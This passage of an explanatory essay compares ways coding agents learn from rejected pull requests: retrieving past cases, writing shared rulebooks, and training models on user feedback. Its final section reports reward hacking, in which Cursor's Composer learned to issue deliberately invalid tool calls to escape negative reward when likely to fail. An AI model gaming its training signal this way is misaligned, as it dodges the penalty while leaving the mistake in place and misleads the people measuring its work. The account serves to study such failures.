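Human objections play a larger part in Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history*, which describes three experiments with the company's AI code reviewer. When the reviewer receives a pull request, the system looks up the linked ticket in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, and searches the same repository for a past ticket with similar text. If it finds a close enough match, it gives the reviewer that ticket's code change, its review comments, or both.

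The first experiment used historical data, in which only 220 of 2,620 tickets had a close enough match. With both kinds of context, the reviewer's precision rose from 5.9% to 8.3% and its recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Of twelve comparisons across the three set-ups, one was significant at the usual 5% level, which could easily happen by chance. Atlassian also tried including matches from other repositories, but decided against it after finding cases where unfamiliar file paths and frameworks distracted the reviewer.

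In a live test on Atlassian's own code, the share of the reviewer's comments that developers acted on by changing code rose from 45.9% to 59.3%, but only 34 runs received any past context.

The third experiment was much larger, covering 15,616 runs on customers' pull requests from 5 to 12 March 2026, in four groups. The resolution rate was 31.92% in the control group of 7,777 runs and 41.90% in the 875 runs that received both old changes and old comments. With old changes alone it was 36.86%, so the old comments seem to have supplied about half of the improvement. The reviewer made slightly fewer comments per run when it had both, 2.11 compared with 2.28, but developers acted on more of them, about 0.88 per run compared with 0.73.

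However, the groups may not be comparable. A run could receive past context only if the system found a similar ticket. Teams with closely matching tickets may do more repetitive work, which could be easier to review with or without the history. The right comparison would be with control runs that also had a match available, but Atlassian doesn't report a resolution rate for those.

In one of Atlassian's cases, the discussion of a similar, earlier change contained an objection missing from the code itself. The reviewer pointed out an unused class because someone reviewing that earlier change had called it dead code, and the developer acted on the comment. Atlassian doesn't separate discussions that ended in a merge from those that ended in a closure, so the experiment is evidence for keeping reviewers' objections in general.

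### A warning before the edit

PROJECTMEM, Malo and Qiu's system, shows an agent past failures just before it edits a file. It keeps a log of issues, attempted fixes, confirmed fixes and decisions, and instructs agents to record the outcome of each attempt. Before changing a file, the agent is supposed to call a check that lists what failed there in the past 30 days, along with open issues and other recent history. In Malo and Qiu's worked example, two fixes for a payment bug have failed. One used a lock that made the problem rarer but didn't remove it, and the other relied on event IDs that turned out to repeat. The next agent to open the file sees both failures. The check is a simple lookup that doesn't use a language model, and by default it only warns.

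Malo and Qiu studied their own work over six months, recording 3,228 events in 27 projects. Of 427 issues that ended in a fix, 86 (20%) had at least one failed attempt first, so in those cases there was something to warn about. They made the check fast enough to run before every edit, cutting its time on a log of 1,500 events from 42 seconds to 79 milliseconds. They didn't measure whether the warnings stopped anyone from repeating a failure. To find out, they propose planting known failed approaches in projects and comparing agents that have the check with agents that don't.

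The check uses only the file the agent is about to edit, so it can't detect whether a new change resembles the old one. An agent returning to the billing file would get a warning about the date library, but an agent adding the same library to the reporting module would not. Someone would also have to record the closure in PROJECTMEM. It automatically logs a commit as a fix if the commit message describes one, so it could log the rejected due-date change as a successful fix.

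### When similar text describes a different situation

The main objection to retrieval is that a search finds similar text, and similar text can describe a different situation. PROJECTMEM has a crude version of this problem in a separate feature, which shares lessons between projects that use the same software library. Malo and Qiu judged that 29 of 46 stored lessons had nothing to do with the library the system had filed them under. Nearly all of these errors involved packages whose names, such as "match" and "build", are also ordinary words. Embeddings should avoid most of these mistakes, but they can cause subtler ones. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that failed tasks they could otherwise solve, because a memory that looked relevant led them to make wrong assumptions.

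Chen and colleagues examined 76 tasks that their agent had solved every time without memory. In runs of those tasks with memory, they found 115 failures that the memory had visibly caused, roughly 3% of the total. Most often the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or the wrong stage of a process, sometimes after finding the right file. In other cases it relied on assumptions that no longer held, changed more than the task required, or stuck to the old approach despite evidence against it. Memory still raised the agent's success rate on tasks it usually failed, from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On tasks it usually solved, the average success rate across the five memory systems fell from 94.0% to about 93.5% once the history included unrelated work.

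These failures are a serious problem for the retrieval view, which depends on the agent judging each case well when it uses it. Chen and colleagues tested only one model, and a stronger one might be better at noticing when a case doesn't apply.

Another remedy is to store the conditions under which a lesson holds. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18. An agent writes "greater than 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18, and the correction is "greater than or equal to 18". A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost identical, but the same correction would introduce a mistake.

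When an action fails, COUNTERMEM tries up to four small variations from the same starting point and saves those that improve the result. Each record includes the original action, the better one, the test results and the conditions for reuse. On a later task, the agent drafts an action. The system then removes any records whose conditions don't fit, and a small trained model chooses one of the remaining records or none.

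Pu and colleagues compared COUNTERMEM with ReasoningBank on tasks designed to look like an earlier one but make the old correction wrong. Using memory made the outcome worse in 27.6% of cases with ReasoningBank and 11.8% with COUNTERMEM. When they deleted the conditions from COUNTERMEM's records, its rate rose to 34.2%. This is good evidence that conditions matter, and that a correction without them can do more harm than a general lesson.

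Conditions may not work as well for rejected proposals. COUNTERMEM can run a test to confirm that a different action would have been better, but nobody can rerun a maintainer's decision. If the maintainer gave no reason, the conditions would be a guess, and an agent might trust them too much. *After the Fix* (2026) proposes comparing conditions with a generic reminder to check the new task, to test whether conditions help because of what they specify or because they make the agent more cautious in general.

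Citations can show that the code has changed since someone saved the note, but not that the new task has a different purpose. In the age example, both requests might involve the same line of code. A stored case therefore probably needs both citations to detect changes in the project and conditions to detect differences between tasks.

### What to store for the billing closure

For the closed date-library pull request, a record along these lines would combine the better-supported parts of these designs.

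| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Invoices issued at the end of a month show the wrong due date |
| Proposal | The full code change, which adds a third-party date library to billing; tests passed |
| Outcome | The maintainer closed it after two days without merging |
| Stated reason | The maintainer's exact words, or "none given" |
| Possible reasons | Licence, billing audits, a ban on new dependencies, a rewrite of billing, too many pull requests; all marked as guesses |
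| Check before use | Does the project now use this library? Has anyone since added an outside package to billing? |
| Provenance | A link to the pull request, the maintainer's name and the date |

Keeping "none given" separate from the guesses is important because if a model replaced it with the most plausible explanation, later agents could not tell that the maintainer never gave that explanation.

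Suppose another agent has to parse timestamps in the reporting module, and the record gives no reason for the earlier closure. The agent doesn't need to work out which explanation is right. Using the built-in date functions would fit every possible reason except "too many pull requests", so the agent should use them if they can do the job. If they can't, it could propose the library and mention the earlier closure in the pull request description, so that the maintainer can easily explain it.

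The agent will benefit from the record only if it sees it in time. A search based on the task description might miss the record, because a request about timestamps in reports has little in common with one about invoices. The tasks become similar later, when the agent decides to add a library. The system should therefore search again when the agent drafts a change to the dependency list, much as COUNTERMEM waits for a draft action and PROJECTMEM runs its check before an edit.

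## The case for shared written rules

An agent that relies on stored cases has to judge whether each one applies. Advocates of shared rules want people to make that judgement in advance. After a rejection, the team agrees on what it means for future work and adds an instruction to the project's rulebook, such as its AGENTS.md file.

The best argument for shared written rules is that they keep people in control of what agents learn. The rules sit in a file in the project's repository, so anyone on the team can read a proposed rule and object before it takes effect. If the rule links to the rejection behind it, a newcomer can check whether the team drew a fair conclusion. If the team deletes the rule, it no longer applies in later sessions. People can't review, trace or delete a change to a model's weights in this way. A written rule also works across products. The team that Aggarwal and Farhady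 Ghalaty describe used two agent interfaces that read the same file, so a correction from one also reached the other.

### Python's record of rejected ideas

Programmers were writing down rejected ideas long before they had AI agents. Developers of the Python language discuss major changes through Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), design documents stored as text files in a versioned repository. *PEP 1* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000), the guide to writing them, calls for a "Rejected Ideas" section in each PEP, listing the ideas that were discussed and rejected, with the reasons, partly to stop people from raising them again. The repository also keeps PEPs that Python's Steering Council rejected outright, because it is "still important to have a record of this fact."

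A reader who knows the reason for a rejection can judge whether it still holds. Instruction files for agents usually omit the reason. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of such files in which 74% of directives had no stated reason. Python's developers keep the record of a decision separate from the rules in force. A Python Enhancement Proposal becomes a historical document once the council has decided on it, and the official description of Python's behaviour is kept elsewhere. A project could similarly keep the closed pull request as the record and put only the resulting instruction in its rulebook.

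However, PEPs are for major proposals, and most bug fixes don't need one. A maintainer who closes dozens of agents' pull requests can't hold a public discussion about each, so a rulebook for agents needs a quicker procedure.

### How the Microsoft team writes a rule

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe a loop with five steps:

1. The agent writes or changes code.
2. The agent works through a self-review checklist before presenting the code.
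3. A human reviewer comments on it.
4. If the team accepts a comment that describes a general class of mistake, someone adds a rule to the instruction file.
5. Every later session loads the updated file.

The engineer who received the comment decides whether the mistake is a one-off or would plausibly recur in a different context. If a new comment shows that an existing rule is too broad or too narrow, the engineer rewrites that rule and keeps its number.

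The entry for the allowlist rule described earlier also lists the rule's number (R17), its category (architecture), the kind of reviewer who prompted it (a human) and the number of the matching item on the self-review checklist. The checklist number is useful because the checklist gives the agent a second chance to apply a rule it missed while writing the code.

Over four weeks, the file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, with no additions in the final week. Even in this deployment, most of the rules didn't start with a person objecting to an agent's work. Human reviewers prompted seven, automated review tools prompted four, production errors prompted three, and the other four came from the team's own analysis.

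The loop also needs a written comment that someone accepted before it can produce a rule. This keeps out many false lessons but discards the many rejections that nobody explained.

### What 74 exposures without a recurrence can show

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked nine classes of error that had led to rules and saw no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures". This is less evidence than it sounds, because the deployment had only 11 recorded sessions. The total counts, for each rule, every session after the rule was introduced, so one late session can count nine times. For example, the rule against disposing of a factory-managed network client dates from the third session, so all eight remaining sessions count as exposures for that rule.

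In many of these exposures, the agent may have had no chance to make the error. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating code. Three were for reviewing pull requests, two for investigating incidents, one for architecture and one for maintaining the repository. An agent reading logs to find the cause of an outage is unlikely to write code that disposes of a network client.

The result depends heavily on how many exposures were real opportunities. If an error recurs with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance of seeing no recurrences is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

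$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With 74 real opportunities, the upper limit is about 4%. With only seven, it is about 35%, which would be a poor result for a rule.

Larger studies suggest that many rules rarely come up. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic compliance tests for 4,123 instructions from real projects. For half of the instructions, the study found no commit by an agent that touched a relevant type of file. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) followed 464 rules for an AI reviewer at GA technologies, a Japanese company, over 65 days. The reviewer never cited 205 of them, although the median rule was available in 27 review sessions. The company's logs can't show whether those 205 rules never applied or the reviewer overlooked them.

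Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they studied one team for four weeks without a control group. They suggest giving the same queue of tasks to agents with and without the rules. Until someone runs that test, the clean record could mean that the rules work well or that most of the errors wouldn't have come up again so soon anyway.

### When two rules conflict

The Microsoft team found one contradiction in its file during a code review. Rule 1 required agents to dispose of every disposable object, meaning that the code should release the object's resources after use. Rule 8 prohibited them from disposing of network clients from a shared factory, because the factory manages those clients. An agent using such a client couldn't follow both rules, so the team narrowed Rule 1.

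This conflict was easy to settle because it was about how the framework behaves, which can be checked. If two maintainers disagreed about outside packages, there would be no such fact to check, so someone with authority would have to decide.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular projects and confirmed contradictions in 16. One file had a rule to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and a later rule to put them in `packages/components`. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily when two rules conflict. About 80% of the files with contradictions had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. If every rejection adds a rule and none are ever removed, the rulebook is therefore likely to end up contradicting itself.

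A rule can also conflict with the project's code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding one sentence that tells agents to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report the conflict. With that sentence, the two agents tested reported the conflicts in all 160 runs. This is a good remedy for outdated descriptions, but it could undermine a rule meant to change how the project works. If older parts of the billing module already used outside packages, an agent that followed the existing code might keep adding more.

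### Bugbot's learned rules

Cursor, which makes one of the coding agents in the AIDev dataset, has automated the writing of rules for Bugbot, its AI code reviewer. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao lists three signals that Bugbot learns from: reactions to its comments, such as a downvote; replies in which developers explain what was wrong; and human reviewers' comments about problems that Bugbot missed. Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules and evaluates them against new pull requests. A candidate that gathers enough support becomes active and influences reviews. Bugbot can disable an active rule if it consistently draws negative signals.

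Because a rule goes through a trial period instead of being written after a single comment, one developer's bad mood is less likely to shape policy. People can also edit or delete the rules. During the beta, users turned learning on in more than 110,000 repositories, and it produced over 44,000 rules, or fewer than one for every two repositories.

According to the documentation for Cursor's *Bugbot*, a learned rule has a name, an instruction and an optional list of file paths. If the list is empty, the rule applies to the whole repository. Teams can see how often developers accepted the findings that involved a rule, and can ask for a table of all the rules that a review included. But the documented fields don't include a reason or a link to the original comments, so a team may struggle to work out why a rule exists.

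When Bugbot left beta in July 2025, developers were resolving 52% of the bugs it reported before merging. The rate has since risen to about 78%. Zhao attributes the improvement "exclusively" to earlier offline experiments, rather than to the learned rules. In those experiments, Cursor changed Bugbot, measured the resolution rate and kept the changes that raised it. Zhao does not compare reviews with and without learned rules.

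The process Zhao describes also learns from merged pull requests, not from the ones that maintainers closed, so it would miss a clear explanation of why the billing project's maintainers refused the date library. A maintainer could save the lesson as a rule by writing it in a comment with "@cursor remember". But the rule would apply to Bugbot's reviews, so the agent that writes the code would encounter it only if Bugbot criticised the next pull request.

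### How much of a rule comes from the reviewer

A link to the original comment makes a rule traceable only if the comment supports the rule. Asada and colleagues checked this for Kleene, GA technologies' system for extracting rules from review comments with language models (again only on merged pull requests). Before drafting a rule, Kleene hides the human comment and has a model review the same change up to three times. It is designed to draft the rule only if the model never makes the comment's point. The model missed the point of 627 of the 974 comments with a recorded test, so about a third of the comments would have given it no new information.

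The researchers then compared 12 rules with the discussions behind them. The AI reviewer had cited 56 clauses from these rules as reasons in its later comments. Only two of the clauses were explicit in the original discussions. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16.

In one case, a human reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule extracted from that comment included an explanation the reviewer had never given, about loops and external calls that grow with the number of items. Two months later, the AI reviewer cited that explanation when it objected to an error notification inside a loop. These 12 rules weren't a representative sample, and the additions may have been useful. But anyone who wanted to dispute the rule would have found that the linked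 comment was about something else.

Asada and colleagues also tested whether extracting rules is worthwhile. They gave a model 20 constructed code changes to review with no extra information, with the original discussion, or with the extracted rule. Ten of the changes had a problem to report. The model fully described 3 of these with no information, 8 with the discussion and 10 with the rule. The difference between 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance, so storing the discussion may provide much of the benefit, as the retrieval view suggests.

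The model may have handled exceptions better with the written rule than with the original discussion. In five cases where one of the rule's exceptions applied, the model still asked for an unwanted change four times with the discussion and twice with the rule. However, the researchers built these cases around the rules' exceptions, which the original discussions might not have mentioned.

### Whether agents follow the rules they load

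An agent can load an instruction and still ignore it. Voria and colleagues could check 2,053 instructions against agents' real commits. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions had just one relevant commit, so they could only be followed always or never. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were still followed always or never.

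The exact percentages are uncertain, because a manual check found that only 71.3% of the compliance tests measured what the instruction asked for. Even so, if agents ignore a rule the first few times, waiting probably won't help. The team should reword the rule or, as *ContextCov* (2026) proposes, turn it into an automatic check.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found better compliance. Agents ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The two studies' results may differ partly because they tested different kinds of instruction. Using a named tool is a simple request, while Voria and colleagues included instructions about matters such as architecture, which agents followed only 38% of the time on average.

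### Why following rules didn't raise success rates

Although the agents in the ETH Zurich study generally followed their instructions, they didn't solve significantly more tasks. The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and on 138 new tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. They also had the agents generate their own instruction files.

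| Instruction file and tasks | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4% | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. Costs rose because the agents ran more tests, read more files and reasoned for longer. Project overviews, which many of the files contained, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

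Khatri reached a similar conclusion in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), using 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with the full file in its prompt. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. Khatri also examined failures that came close to passing and found that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. In one, the agent built the right optimisation but introduced a bug.

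One instruction did seem to change how Claude Code worked. It was a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time. The result comes from only five tasks, but it is a plausible example of a rule that saves effort without affecting whether the code is correct.

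Rules could still be useful despite these results, because both studies judged an agent's success by tests. For their new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues asked for tests that any implementation would pass if it solved the problem. By design, such tests don't check how the agent solved it. The agent's date-library change also passed the billing project's tests, but the maintainer still closed it.

Suppose a rule makes the next agent use built-in date functions instead. The change in behaviour $\delta$ is large. If $s$ measures whether the tests pass, the gain $\Delta J$ is zero, since both versions pass. If $s$ measures whether the maintainer merges the change, the gain could be as large as 1 on that task.

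The two evaluations therefore give good reason not to expect a rulebook to make agents much better at fixing bugs, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents rejections. The Microsoft deployment doesn't settle that question either, because it had no control group. A better experiment would compare how many proposals maintainers merge with and without a particular rule, using tasks where the rule applies. GitHub's trial of Copilot Memory shows that a company can measure merges this way.

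Meanwhile, the file adds to the cost of every session, even if none of its rules apply. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. That would include a rule about which packages the billing module accepts, but usually not a description of the project's folders.

### The rule for the billing module

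If the maintainer closed the date-library pull request without giving a reason, the team shouldn't write a rule yet. It can't answer the Microsoft team's question of whether the mistake would recur in a different context until it knows what the mistake was. The team could keep the case on record and ask the maintainer why the pull request was closed.

Suppose the maintainer replies that auditors examine every outside package that billing uses. The team could then write a rule using the format from *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that derives rules from coding agents' mistakes. Its rules specify when they apply, what not to do, any exceptions, what to do instead and at what stage of the work to apply them. Adding the reason and source from the Microsoft format gives:

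| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| When | A change affects the billing module |
| Do not | Add an outside package |
| Unless | Empty until the maintainer names an exception |
| Instead | Use the language's built-in functions; if they can't do the job, ask the maintainer before writing the code |
| Apply at | Before editing the list of dependencies |
| Reason | Auditors examine every outside package that billing uses |
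| Source | Links to the closed pull request and the maintainer's reply, with the date |

The exception is left blank because a model asked to complete the table would probably invent a reasonable one, as happened with many of the clauses at GA technologies.

The team would submit the rule as a separate pull request for the billing maintainer to review. If the real objection was to the library's licence, or if the auditors' requirement also covers reporting, the maintainer can correct the wording before any agent loads it.

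## The case for training the model on rejections

Writing a rule requires knowing why a proposal was rejected, and many rejections come without a reason. The case for training is that a company can still learn from these rejections by collecting many of them and using them to adjust the model's weights.

Training on rejections works best when there are many of them and each holds very little information. A programmer who ignores a suggested line of code may have disliked it or may not have noticed it. But if programmers see 10,000 suggestions of one kind and accept 30% of them, the standard error of that figure is about half a percentage point. The company then knows fairly precisely how welcome such suggestions are, even though nobody explained their decisions. But averaging removes only random errors, so it can't correct for proposals that an inactivity timer closed.

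Lessons in the weights also take up no room in the context window, unlike a rulebook, which the model has to read on every run. Training can also teach judgement that is difficult to write down. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that some tools are very hard to describe briefly to a model, and that training can teach the model the best way to use them. Cassano thinks Composer, Cursor's coding model, would know what to do even without a prompt.

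The billing project couldn't do this alone, because it has too few closed pull requests and the weights of the model it uses probably belong to another company. Training is mainly an option for companies that develop agents and can see many users' decisions, provided those users have consented.

### How Cursor Tab learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to take the actions that earn high rewards.

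Sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information for even a perfect model to guess what a programmer will do next. The model should then show nothing. One way to achieve this is to filter its suggestions. In 2022 GitHub Copilot had a filter that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions.

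Suppose the reward is $a$ when the programmer accepts a suggestion, $-b$ when the programmer rejects it, and zero when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$a\,p - b\,(1-p)$$

This is greater than zero only if

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Jackson and colleagues give the example of a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of 0.25 for a rejected one, which puts the threshold at a 25% chance of acceptance. A suggestion with a 40% chance then earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Only the ratio of reward to penalty affects the threshold. Equal values would raise it to 50%, and with no penalty the model should show every suggestion. Choosing the penalty therefore means deciding how many unwanted suggestions one useful suggestion is worth, which is three at a 25% threshold. Cursor's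 real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is the model's set of probabilities for each possible action. Let $x$ be the state of the programmer's code, $y$ the model's action, $R$ the reward and $\theta$ the weights. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

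The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the suggested action $y$ more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction after an acceptance and in the opposite direction after a rejection, so nobody has to explain what was wrong with the suggestion.

The formula is valid only if the actions come from the model that Cursor is currently training. After each update, the old data come from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh decisions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

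The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30% (Cursor doesn't give the real figure), programmers would have accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. The new model would have made 790 suggestions, and programmers would have accepted about 303 and rejected 487.

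This is good evidence that unexplained rejections can teach a model when to hold back without making it less useful. The model did not just learn to propose less. However, the post doesn't describe a randomised comparison of the two models, so other differences between them may have contributed.

Tab also earns zero reward for any suggestion it withholds, whether or not the programmer would have welcomed it. Training can therefore reveal excessive caution only if the model shows some borderline suggestions, which is one reason these methods allow it to act partly at random.

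### A new version of Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described how it had extended this approach to Composer, which handles whole tasks. Companies usually train coding models in simulated projects. But simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, so Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with real users. Each cycle has five steps:

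1. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from its work with users.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions, meaning things that the previous version did better.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

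The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Users also sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for responses. Cursor gives no margins of error or starting rates, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter. The results do cover a kind of rejection that most other systems miss, since a user who undoes an edit leaves no closed pull request and usually no comment.

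Pull requests would be harder to learn from. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, whereas the billing maintainer took two days. By then, Cursor could have released nine newer versions. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's behaviour is harder and more likely to reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps. They expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result. Feedback from a pull request closed without explanation is also rare, but it lacks that clarity.

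The signal is also so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see progress. One maintainer's rule about billing would barely affect a batch drawn from all of Cursor's users, and any effect it had would change the model for everyone. This is a serious limitation if a growing share of rejections are about what one project's maintainers intend, as Lin and colleagues' data on CodeRabbit suggest. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which might help large companies more than small projects.

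### Turning a rejection into a preference pair

A rejected proposal is more useful for training if there is an accepted alternative to compare it with. Suppose the billing maintainer had replaced the date library with a built-in function and merged the result. The agent's version and the merged version would form a preference pair, meaning two responses to the same task, one of which a person preferred.

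Companies used to train a separate reward model on such pairs and then use its scores for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, skips that step and trains on the pairs directly, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with language feedback. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

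$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_w$ is the accepted version and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. This $\beta$ is different from the reliability measure that Jeon and colleagues call $\beta$. Each version gets a score for how much more probable it has become since training began, and the loss falls as the accepted version's score rises relative to the rejected version's.

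At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the built-in function and halves that of the library, then with $\beta$ at 0.5, the value of $\sigma$ rises to two thirds and the loss falls to about 0.41.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it would also fall if both versions became less probable, provided the rejected one dropped further. The agent would then learn to avoid the library without becoming more likely to write the version the maintainer wanted.

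A pair also doesn't show which difference mattered. The merged version may be shorter, use other variable names and include an extra test, and the loss favours all of these changes equally. The pair doesn't include the auditors' requirement. Tayal and colleagues describe preference training as the most compressed way to use verbal feedback, because it reduces a whole judgement to one number. Thousands of pairs about the same issue might separate the change that mattered from the accidental ones, but a project would seldom have that many. If the lesson affects work outside billing, the training has overgeneralised, which another training method, C3PO, tries to limit.

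Most closed proposals don't provide a natural pair, because nobody writes an accepted version. A company could create more pairs by matching closed proposals with whatever later fixed the same bug, but the pairs would be misleading for duplicates. If a colleague was merely quicker to fix the bug, training would treat the agent's equally good fix as worse.

### Training that keeps the reviewer's words

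Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model on the feedback itself instead of converting it to a score. "Correct but redundant" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although they call for different changes. In their method, called a feedback-conditional policy, the model sees a task together with the feedback that some response received, and learns to produce that response. Bad responses are useful too, since the feedback accurately describes what was wrong with them. After training, the user adds the feedback they would like to receive to the task, and the model produces a response likely to earn it.

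With $c$ for the feedback, the model learns to approximate

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, y)$$

This is Bayes' rule again. The first factor is how likely the original model was to write response $y$, and the second is how likely that response was to draw feedback $c$. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of date bugs with a library and 40% with built-in functions, and that 5% of the library fixes and 60% of the built-in ones draw the comment "no concerns". If the user asks for a response that would draw "no concerns", the weights are 0.03 for the library and 0.24 for the built-in functions, so the agent should choose the built-in functions about 89% of the time.

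Luo and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A second model, GPT-5-nano, stood in for the person giving feedback. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed set of responses. They then had it generate new responses while aiming for positive feedback, and trained it on GPT-5-nano's comments on them. Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that used only GPT-5-nano's numerical scores, reached 38.4%.

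Training on comments therefore worked about as well as training on scores. Mathematics may be a poor test of whether comments have an advantage, because an answer is right or wrong and a score captures most of what matters. The method could have more to offer in code review, where the reason for a decision determines how widely it applies, but the experiment didn't test this. Every response in the experiment also received an honest comment, which is far from how maintainers treat agents' pull requests. The quality of the comments made some difference in a separate comparison, where accuracy was 32.8% with casual remarks of the kind a user might make and 35.3% with structured criticism.

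The method can also reinforce itself in unwanted ways. When the desired feedback included praise for being concise, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length. A coding agent that aimed for comments such as "small and easy to review" might shrink its changes in the same way, until they no longer fixed the bug.

Cursor has a method for correcting a single step in an agent's run with written feedback. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a run can last hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a reward for the whole run gives little indication of which step went wrong. In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

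To correct it, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then removes the hint and trains the same model to move its probabilities towards these, for that step only. The loss is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Cursor also continues ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole run.

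The method trains the model to act as if it had been given an instruction, even when it hasn't. For the billing case, the hint might be "Billing must not use outside packages", inserted at the point where the agent edits the list of dependencies. But the new habit would affect every project that uses Composer, including those that allow outside packages. The method is better suited to behaviour that is wrong in any project, and Cursor used it for behaviours such as coding style and communication. Cursor doesn't report how much the method achieved by itself, or whether any of the hints came from users' rejections.

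### Two ways Composer escaped a bad score

The main objection to training on rejections is that a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the mistake. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. Cursor found two cases of it while training Composer on real use.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by issuing an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

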